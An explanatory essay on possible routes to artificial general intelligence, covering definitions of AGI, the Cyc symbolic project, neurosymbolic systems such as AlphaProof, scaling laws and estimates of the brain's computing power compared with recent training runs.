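# Routes to artificial general intelligence, and whether they could all fail together

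## What general intelligence means and which routes lead to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches human performance across most or all cognitive tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that nobody calls a search engine AGI, because being superhuman at one task is different from being good at most of them. Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any one person for at least a decade, and a spreadsheet instantly does sums that would take an accountant all day, but neither can do most cognitive tasks. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since the 1950s, using approaches that sometimes have very little in common. Some write down rules of reasoning, some train large networks on data, some imitate evolution, and some hope to copy a brain neuron by neuron.

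There is no agreement on how much "most or all" should cover, and the choice affects the date given for the arrival of general intelligence. For a survey of experts, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, chose a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in a 2012 essay on machine intelligence, required virtually all domains. Imagine a machine that matches people in six professions out of ten, including keeping books, drafting contracts and teaching school chemistry, but cannot carry out original research or pick up an unfamiliar craft. It meets the professions definition and fails the other. If engineers then need twenty more years to close the gap, two forecasters who agree on every fact about the technology but use different definitions will give dates twenty years apart,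 and both will be right. Leaving aside jobs that need a body, a machine that matches people in virtually all domains can also do most professions, so the professions definition will be met no later than the stricter one.

Even the looser definition is ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have said whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. In a country with ten professions where six workers in ten keep shops, a machine that could do everything except shopkeeping would pass under the first reading but not the second. One of their experts also wrote back that they could not tell what a "typical human" was. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) takes that complaint much further. It argues that people differ too widely, and that there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up abilities, so "human-level" is a sociological comparison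 and cannot serve as a formal definition. That seems correct mathematically. It matters less for forecasting, where anyone can fix a list of tasks and a comparison group in advance, although people mostly don't.

A survey of 2,778 AI researchers suggests how much wording alone can shift an answer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when all human labour would become automatable. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, records a definition of full automation that only requires that machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together.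 At least part of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people hear the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, instead explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, which is not part of the recorded definition.

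Companies have added their own definitions. According to Fletcher and Khan, OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Google's definition refers to most cognitive tasks. They also describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, a threshold that a company could reach by selling more subscriptions without improving its systems. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said much the same about his company's GPT-6 Astra. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

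A claim that AGI has arrived is hard to dispute without a definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests a common version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only the family that counts task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, on psychologists' test batteries, or on ranked levels of capability did not support it, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for the newest systems, but the disagreement between the definitions is a more durable finding.

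The broad definition of general intelligence (the ability to do most or all cognitive tasks) is adequate for comparing lines of research, as long as the same standard applies to all of them. The relevant date is when such a machine first exists. Sarma and colleagues distinguish this from the date when many people use it and the date when it changes the economy, either of which could come much later.

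### The lines of research

The oldest approach is *symbolic AI*, in which researchers build programs that reason by applying explicit rules to human-readable statements. They assume that something like logic underlies human thought. They still have to find out which statements a machine needs, how to supply them all, and whether ordinary logic is sufficient. *Four Paths to AI* (Connell and Livingston, 2007), a catalogue of approaches, describes one camp that thinks machines need only the million or so facts of everyday life, and another that thinks they need a richer logic first.

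Engineers who build large *neural networks* leave most of that work to training. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are learned from data. People who favor this route assume that the essentials are already known and that bigger networks on faster hardware will supply the rest, an attitude Connell and Livingston label "Just add more X!" It is still unknown how much more is needed and whether performance will level off at an unacceptably low level first.

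An *evolutionary algorithm* varies candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and repeats. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any insight into how intelligence works, so researchers know the method has worked at least once. They don't know whether anyone could afford the computing it would need, and they would have to design an environment that selects for general intelligence. In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom gives an extreme example of replacing insight with computing power. He says AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, would be superintelligent on a large enough computer, but that such a computer is physically impossible.

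*Whole brain emulation* means a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. In Bostrom's outline, technicians would preserve a brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, and programmers would combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a very powerful computer. This route copies the brain's existing design, and Bostrom thinks it requires no deep new theory. The open problems are the scanning, the neuron models and the computing power.

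The routes differ most sharply in how much understanding they require. Someone who builds a mind from scratch has to invent the design, and nobody can say in advance how many ideas are missing, whereas someone who copies a brain can do so without fully understanding its design. But Connell and Livingston point out that without a theory it is hard to tell whether the copied details are the relevant ones; aeroplanes, for example, turned out not to need feathers. Emulation therefore probably requires enough understanding to decide what to leave out.

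*Neuroscience* is a less literal way of learning from the brain. Researchers look for the principles the brain uses to compute and write new programs based on them, ignoring most of the biology. They assume that the brain's methods will also work on a computer. Bostrom lists some principles already known, such as learning from reward and processing sensory input in layers, and guesses that a few more may be enough. Nobody knows what the remaining principles are or how many are needed.

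*Cognitive science* starts from behaviour and from experiments on memory, attention and problem solving. Its most direct attempt at AGI is the *cognitive architecture*, a program that implements a theory of the human mind's fixed structure. Its builders assume that such a structure exists and that psychologists have found a good part of it. They still need to find the rest, and a way for the program to acquire knowledge on its own.

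*Biotechnology* covers two different projects. In one, researchers grow living neurons on electronic chips and try to train them, relying on the cells' own ability to learn and looking for a way to direct it at useful tasks. In the other, people use genetics to raise human intelligence, for instance by choosing among embryos, and leave building the machine to the scientists who result. This second project takes the human being as its working design. Geneticists would need to learn which of many small genetic differences matter and by how much, and the children would then have to grow up before they could do the research.

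### Routes and contributions

A field can be a *route* in the strict sense, a line of research that ends in AGI if it succeeds, or a *contribution*, which supplies a part to another route. Counting all of these fields as routes would ignore that difference.

Emulation is a route because, if the copying works, it produces a mind with a human's general abilities, without an added ingredient from another field's theory of intelligence. A single emulated nurse would not immediately meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, but copies of her could train for other professions. Faster hardware is a contribution rather than a route, because it still needs a program to run. It makes neural networks, evolutionary search and emulation cheaper to run. Most of psychology is also a contribution. A correct theory of human memory is not a machine, but it may help an engineer decide what kind of memory to build.

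Neuroscience contributes to more than one route. It would provide the scans for an emulation, and it has already contributed ideas to neural networks. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) mention Hubel and Wiesel's discovery that the brain processes vision in a hierarchy, which later inspired the convolutional networks that computers use to recognise images. Work on one route can also help another before it is finished. Bostrom expects that work on emulation would contribute to brain-inspired AI before anyone had emulated a whole person. He also expects that more intelligent humans would speed up computer science in general. He therefore sees the genetic project as an indirect path, since it doesn't produce a machine itself.

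Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire shows how easily routes to AGI can be confused with things that help along those routes. It asked which research approaches might "contribute the most" to a machine of the kind they had defined, and respondents could tick as many as they liked from a list that included whole brain emulation, faster computing hardware, large-scale datasets and cognitive science. This is a reasonable way to ask what will help, but reading the list as a set of separate chances at AGI would be a mistake, because counting neural networks and the chips they run on as two chances counts the same chance twice.

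### What it would take for all of them to fail

If any one of the several routes to AGI succeeds, AGI arrives, so it fails to arrive only if every route fails. Philosophers call this kind of argument *disjunctive*: an outcome is likely because any one of several things would bring it about. The claim that every route must fail for AGI not to arrive is close to true by definition, provided that the list of routes includes combinations of half-successful routes and methods nobody has thought of yet (Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire had a box for approaches "currently completely unknown"). How likely AGI is still depends on how likely each route is to succeed, and on whether the routes would fail for the same reason.

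The importance of shared reasons for failure is easy to underrate. Two events are *independent* when learning that one has happened doesn't change the chance of the other. The chance of both is then the two chances multiplied together. If learning that one has happened does change the chance of the other, the events are *dependent*, and multiplying their separate chances gives the wrong answer.

Suppose someone with an early flight sets three alarm clocks, each of which fails one morning in ten. If the clocks fail independently, all three fail together one morning in a thousand (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). Now suppose all three run on mains power, and power cuts on eight nights in a hundred cause most of the failures. Each clock still fails one morning in ten, but all three now fail together on about eight mornings in a hundred, roughly eighty times as often. A fourth mains clock would barely help.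 Adding a wind-up clock that also fails one morning in ten would bring the chance of oversleeping below one in a hundred, because a power cut cannot stop it.

The power cut is a *common cause*, a single event that makes several things fail at once. If chips stopped improving, neural networks, evolutionary search and emulation could all suffer together, because they rely on the same supply of computer hardware. Choosing among embryos depends on it much less. One route's failure can also make another's less likely, if researchers move their money and talent from the first to the second.

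## Symbolic computation: Cyc

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the symbolic approach its best-known justification. They described a *physical symbol system*, a machine that holds symbols joined into larger structures and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those structures. Their hypothesis, as quoted in Rutgers University's *Lecture 2 Quotes*, is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A slide from Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* gives their explanation of the two adjectives. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence.

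Someone who wants to build AGI only needs the claim of sufficiency, since it wouldn't matter if brains worked in some other way. But that claim leaves open how large the system must be and how to organise it. A computer running a neural network is arguably a physical symbol system too, because it stores patterns of bits and transforms them by rule. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if nobody ever reached general intelligence by writing down rules. Cyc, the longest and most expensive attempt to do so, relied on a much narrower idea: that general intelligence would follow from enough human-readable statements of common sense and good enough methods for drawing conclusions from them. (Soar and ACT-R, which model the human mind, also work on symbols but have a different aim.)

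### Lenat's plan

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984, after two of his earlier programs had stopped producing new ideas. The first, the Automated Mathematician, began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at the prime numbers, then got stuck on elementary arithmetic. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. It won a war-game tournament in 1981 with a good deal of help from Lenat, but it too stopped producing new ideas. Lenat decided that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from a huge store of ordinary knowledge, and that a machine would need the same store.

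The *expert systems* of the time, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one subject, had a related shortcoming. Lenat liked to tell the story of one that diagnosed a rusty car with measles because the user had reported reddish spots and the program had rules about rashes but none about cars.

Lenat planned for staff to write down enough common sense by hand for Cyc to understand ordinary text. Cyc would then learn by reading, with each new fact making the next one easier to learn, and once it had caught up with human knowledge it would run its own experiments. Lenat compared the first stage to priming a pump. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world. He thinks Lenat at first expected the search for correct inferences to be the main difficulty.

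### Statements, contexts and reasoners

Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, give the fullest recent account of Cyc in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They explain that Cyc's staff found common sense by looking at what writers leave out. For example, in a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn while its head was still wet, readers know that the wet head belongs to the horse, because barns don't have heads. The staff would write that down, then look for the most general version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads".

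Generalising saved Cyc's staff a lot of work. Recording separately that no mouse is a moose, no moose is a trout and so on, for ten thousand kinds of living things, would take around a hundred million statements. The staff instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added a single rule that two groups don't overlap unless one contains the other.

The staff wrote all this in CycL, a formal language that by the late 1980s had the power of *higher-order logic*, which allows statements about other statements. CycL can therefore express what one government wants another to believe about a third. Most symbolic systems use simpler languages because computers can reason with them faster, but a simpler language would have left out much of what people say every day.

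Nearly every statement in Cyc is true only by default. For example, teachers mostly sit at work, gym teachers are an exception, and a particular gym teacher with a broken leg is an exception to the exception. When arguments conflict, Cyc gathers the arguments for and against each answer and generally ranks more specific arguments higher. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but in their example most people in Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc concludes that Fred probably speaks Basque.

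Other conflicts disappear once the statements are in separate *contexts*. Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world context, so Cyc can answer questions about both without contradicting itself. Contexts also keep statements short. For example, rules in the context for 2023 don't each have to include the date. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts and can create others by combining them.

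To draw conclusions quickly, Cyc also needed many specialised, hand-built reasoning modules. It had 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles chains such as "Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States", and so on up to the Milky Way. It works out every chain in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in a single step. Other modules solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. On a hard problem, Cyc uses the fastest module that can make progress, then repeats the process on what remains.

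Cyc also had a general theorem prover behind its modules that could in principle work on any query. Lenat admits in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. About ten years before the paper, his team quietly turned it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

### One query from rules to answer

Lenat and Marcus illustrate the underlying logic with a parent who sees their daughter take her first step. The question is whether the parent is smiling. Six stored rules are enough to answer it:

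1. A daughter is one of a person's children.
2. People love their children.
3. Anyone who sees an event knows who did it and what they did.
4. For a person, taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
6. People smile when something makes them happy.

In the store, these rules are formulas. The second is

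(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

which means that whenever a person x has a child y, x loves y.

To prove that the parent is smiling, the program first assumes that the parent is not. Rules 1 and 2 imply that people love their daughters, so this parent loves this girl. According to the scene description, she had never walked before, so by rules 3 and 4 the parent knows that she has accomplished something significant. Rule 5 then implies that the parent is happy, and rule 6 implies that the parent is smiling, which contradicts the assumption. The program drops the assumption and answers yes. If the user asks why, it can print the whole chain of reasoning.

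This is an argument, not a proof, because each rule has exceptions. Suppose each of the six rules holds 95 times in 100 and the exceptions are independent. All six then hold about 74 times in 100 (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step relied on a different rule that held 99 times in 100, the whole chain would hold only about 37 times in 100. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, and Cyc does look for counter-arguments, but long chains of mostly true rules are much less reliable than they look.

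### What Lenat predicted and what happened

According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, excerpted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc eventually grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. Lenat and Marcus give the same figure for labour and "tens of millions" for the assertions. At 2,000 hours per person-year, Liu's figures work out to roughly $7 and eight minutes of work per assertion.

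Around 1990, Lenat expected that by 1995 Cyc would learn more easily by reading than from its staff. He thought it would need about ten million facts to reach that point. In 2001, he expected internet volunteers to speed up the work, so that Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as a typical person, and would have learned everything humanity knows by 2011.

Cyc passed ten million facts years late, and it did not start to learn by itself. In 2015, when it had about 15 million assertions, Lenat said the pump was 95 per cent primed. A year later he called Cyc more or less done and turned to selling it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a new company, Lucid, was developing a personal assistant with Cyc's general knowledge. Lucid was also helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies,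 which required adding medical information to Cyc and building an interface for doctors. In 2023, the year Lenat died, people were still checking every new rule by hand before adding it. Liu concludes that the project failed.

Cyc's makers published so little that it is hard to say how well it reasons. Marcus himself complained in a 2015 article with the computer scientist Ernest Davis that no systematic evaluation of Cyc had been published, though several organisations had evaluated it privately. A year later, Davis wrote that most AI researchers regarded Cyc as a very elaborate failure, and he asked its makers to choose any task on which it visibly excelled.

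### Why the route stalled

Lenat planned for people to enter common sense into Cyc by hand only until it could learn the rest by reading. But to read, Cyc had to translate English into CycL, which itself requires common sense, because "pen" can mean something to write with or somewhere to keep sheep. Lenat thought Cyc could do this once people had entered enough knowledge. Perhaps some amount would be enough, but 30 million assertions were not. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total because the work lost coherence, so he could not simply hire more people.

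Cyc also showed a subtler form of the brittleness that Lenat had seen in expert systems. It once inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. Its staff had entered a rule that bronze remains bronze in any state, but nobody had thought to add that a statue needs its shape. Such gaps go unnoticed until a question exposes them, and fixing each one means writing another rule. Likewise, when Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they avoided such long reasoning and often wrote a new module based on the answer. Cyc's progress in a new field therefore depended on people who already knew how to do the work.

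Adding statements made Cyc more capable in one sense. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from the stored rules could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, but all of them already followed from what the staff had entered. Deduction can show that the parent is smiling, but it cannot discover that parents love their children if nobody has entered that rule. A neural network picks up many regularities from its training data without anyone writing them down, so more data and computing can improve it across many subjects at once. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" treats this as a general pattern in AI research. Cyc had no comparable way to improve, so doubling its budget would have bought more rules and perhaps a better expert system.

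It is less clear how much this counts against the symbolic route as a whole. Cyc never reached the 100 million assertions that Lenat thought a typical person has, but that is a weak reason to say that nobody has properly tried the experiment, because he also reckoned that around ten million facts should have been enough for Cyc to learn mainly by reading. Cyc's history does not rule out a symbolic system that learns its own rules from data, since Cyc's rules came from people.

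### The defenders' reply

Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not deep or broad enough and that its English is worse than ChatGPT's. But they argue that language models lack strengths that Cyc has. A model learns to produce plausible text, which is not always correct. They mention a physician who asked ChatGPT for a source and received a convincing reference to a journal article that did not exist. Cyc can show every step behind an answer and where each rule came from. They also argue that people rarely write down what everybody knows. For example, hardly anyone has written that people believe cats can breathe, and ChatGPT got a question of this kind wrong.

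Lenat and Marcus therefore proposed combining Cyc with a language model. Cyc would check the model's claims, generate millions of common-sense statements to train it on, and supply explanations. The model would translate English into CycL, a task that had held Cyc back for decades. In a trial, GPT-3 translated a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into a formula that looked almost right, but it represented the date as the thing that touched the object. Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts.

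The point about explanations is the strongest part of this case. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could account for each link, such as a mutation that affected a protein and, many steps later, weakened bone. Some chains implied further facts that the researchers could check in patients' records, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D. The argument about unwritten common sense is weaker. A text that never states that cats breathe may still describe cats panting or drowning, and a model can learn from that. The chatbot errors in the paper date from 2023, so they are poor evidence about the systems of 2026.

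Cyc also influenced other software. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on it in its early years, said in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways to represent context and organise hierarchies, have affected most people's lives. Lenat and Marcus no longer present Cyc as a complete route, because they think any trustworthy general AI will have to combine the two approaches.

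### Proof checkers and other hybrids

Combinations of this kind now exist, although the best-known ones don't include Cyc. Researchers call them *neurosymbolic* because they combine a neural network with explicit symbolic reasoning. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) names Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as a prominent example, along with systems that pair language models with Lean. Lean is a formal language for mathematics with a program that checks proofs written in it.

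In AlphaProof, a neural network proposes the steps of a proof and Lean verifies them. Suppose the task is to show that the sum of two even numbers is even. The network might propose writing the numbers as 2m and 2n, then rewriting their sum as 2(m + n). Lean accepts this because each step follows from the rules of arithmetic. If the network proposes 2mn instead, Lean rejects the step. The network can make any number of bad guesses without Lean accepting a false proof, and engineers can use the accepted proofs as training material.

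This division of labour avoids most of what went wrong with Cyc. The network supplies the ideas, so nobody has to write down in advance how mathematicians think. Lean's rules have no exceptions, so a proof of a thousand steps is as secure as a proof of two. But the subject is narrower than Cyc's. Mathematics has an exact standard of correctness, which does not exist for questions such as whether a parent is smiling. AlphaProof also adds little as a separate chance at AGI, because it depends on a good neural network. If networks stopped improving, Lean would still check proofs perfectly, but it would receive fewer good ones.

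Marra and colleagues think people dismiss neurosymbolic systems for several mistaken reasons. One is the belief that the symbolic part must be *differentiable*. Engineers train a neural network by calculating how a small change in each connection strength would change its error, and a logical rule that only answers true or false gives them no gradual change to measure. But the calculation only has to work for the network's part. Imagine a network that looks at two handwritten digits and gives a probability for each possible reading, while an ordinary rule of addition does the sum. If the correct total is 5, training can increase

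P(total = 5) = p₁(0)p₂(5) + p₁(1)p₂(4) + … + p₁(5)p₂(0),

where p₁(0) is the probability the network gives to the first digit being 0, and so on. This quantity changes smoothly with the network's probabilities, although addition itself is not something anyone can adjust.

The formula multiplies probabilities, so it assumes the two readings are independent. Critics sometimes see this assumption as a limitation of the whole field, but Marra and colleagues reply that it is a choice made in particular models. Some hybrids directly represent how one symbol depends on another, and others derive the dependence from a shared cause, such as a power cut that stops several alarm clocks.

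They also reject the claim that such systems cannot scale. Exact reasoning over many uncertain symbols can become infeasible because the number of combinations may grow exponentially. Approximate methods can avoid much of that computation, and one protein-design system trained on examples with several thousand interacting amino acids. However, the approximations may sacrifice accuracy or guarantees. The paper also grew out of a workshop of researchers who work on these methods, so its optimistic assessment is not independent.

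A harder problem, which the paper acknowledges, is making sure a symbol has the same meaning in the network as in the rules. Suppose engineers give the network three handwritten digits and only the rule that the first two must add up to the third. The network can satisfy the rule every time by reading every digit as zero.

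## Faster hardware: large neural networks

People who build large neural networks rely on training and a great deal of computing to find what Cyc's staff tried to enter by hand. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early reason to expect this to work in an online debate with Hanson about the future of AI (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). He thought Newell and Simon had made a "giant mistake" in "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He argued that most human skill is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as a vast store of knowledge.

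### How computing becomes capability

A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its connection strengths start out random, so its first guesses are no better than chance. The computer compares each guess with the token that actually followed, adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with more text. These adjustments tend to produce a network that can multiply, even though nobody teaches it arithmetic, because multiplying helps it predict what follows "17 × 24 =" in a textbook.

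Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per connection for each token, two for the guess and four for the correction. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 as having 175 billion connection strengths and 300 billion tokens of training text. Training it therefore took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, operations (FLOP). Engineers can use more computing by enlarging the network, giving it more text, or both.

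A *scaling law* describes what the extra spending buys. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C is the amount of computing, C₀ is a constant and L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent (e⁻²). Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The loss falls to 1.78 and the typical probability rises to about 17 per cent. This is a small return on ten times the computing, but the next tenfold increase brings the same proportional reduction. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann added a floor to the formula, since no model can be certain which word a writer will choose. The team also found that network size and training text should grow together.

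The law predicts only loss. Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.78 whether a model can draft a contract. Abilities have improved as loss has fallen, but the claim that they will keep improving until they reach general intelligence is an extrapolation that the formula alone doesn't support.

Developers have since found other ways to use computing. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the connections to make the successful attempts more likely. The model can learn from its own attempts as well as from human text. Developers also let models reason for longer before answering, which uses more computing on each question. The model writes out intermediate steps, tries alternatives and goes back over its work.

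A model that solves a hard problem on one attempt in ten will solve it at least once in twenty independent attempts about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Something still has to pick out a correct attempt, which is easy if the answer is a program that passes or fails a test, but hard if it is an essay on ethics.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Some of this gain may be a one-off. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company that raises that share from 1 to 50 per cent gets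 fifty times as much reinforcement learning from the same budget, but after that it can at most double the amount without spending more.

### Sutton's general claim

Before most of this happened, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing amounts of computing have outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in their own knowledge of the problem look like the best way to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, computing gets cheap enough for simpler methods to overtake theirs.

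His main examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play succeeded at Go about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods that did far more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

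The history is persuasive, although Sutton chose the cases. Chess and Go are also unusually favourable cases, because a computer can play millions of games and the winner is always clear. In vision, the winning networks kept some human design, including convolution, which applies the same small detector across a whole image.

Sutton's argument is about which methods work best, and the best method could still fall short of general intelligence. He wanted agents that "can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. A language model trained only on human writing is arguably the second kind, and reinforcement learning moves it some way towards the first.

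In 1998, Hanson pointed out an awkward consequence of this kind of view. If the typical researcher's computer sets the pace of AI, he asked Moravec, why not fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers?

### How much computing a brain does

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated how much computing a human brain does. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written robot-vision programs that did a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. A program needed around 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

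Moravec checked this against chess. By his measure, machines had reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of a human brain's power, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. The check is loose, because a tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible. He forecast in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. That was about right by his own estimate of the power needed, since by 2020 a chip costing around $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

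That figure comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for a new estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, objected that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can also anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting. The scaling is uncertain too, because the brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's retina figure therefore gives anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Newer neural-network models of the retina do far more computing and suggest 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, though Carlsmith doubts that all of it is necessary.

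Carlsmith put more weight on counting the brain's signals. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. A simple model needs about one FLOP to represent the effect of each signal. He allowed up to 100 in case the biology is more complicated, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He guessed that learning and the brain's other forms of signalling would fit within the same range.

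Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. These are estimates of what would be enough, and less might do. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build one, though a better design might use fewer. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he warns that neuroscientists do not agree on the answer and that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures.

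### Thirty years of thought against one training run

Moravec and Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but training one takes much more. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train. A fairer comparison for a training run might therefore be all the computation a person's brain does while they grow up and learn a profession.

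Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, and that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) used 4.6 × 10²⁶ to train Grok-3. The ratios depend heavily on the estimate of the brain:

| Brain's computing (FLOP/s) | Thirty-year total (FLOP) | GPT-4's training, as a multiple | Grok-3's training, as a multiple |
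|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | about 10²² | 2,200 | 49,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | about 10²⁴ | 22 | 490 |
| 10¹⁷ | about 10²⁶ | 0.22 | 4.9 |
| 10²¹ | about 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

If Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing speed is right, GPT-4's training used 22 times as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, so a shortage of training computation did not keep it from general intelligence. Yet GPT-4 could not do most of what a thirty-year-old can. Either the brain learns far more efficiently than present networks, or the comparison leaves something out.

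Both are probably true. Sublime reports that Meta trained its LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion words, which would take a person more than 10,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep. People evidently learn to speak and reason from much less text. But a child also learns through eyes, hands and other people, and is born with a brain already shaped by evolution, whereas a network starts with random connections. The comparison therefore removes one reason to think AGI is far away, but doesn't show that it is near. If the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, Grok-3's training used only about a two-thousandth of the computation a brain does in thirty years.

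### More chips, longer runs and better methods

The computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. If growth could continue at that rate, even a two-thousandfold shortfall would disappear in under five years.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending more money, and better chips explain only part of it. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. Together, these would increase training compute 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the observed growth. Some of the money pays for longer training runs. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to training time. It expects that overall growth could slow after 2027 if training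 runs stop getting longer, unless companies train on more chips to compensate.

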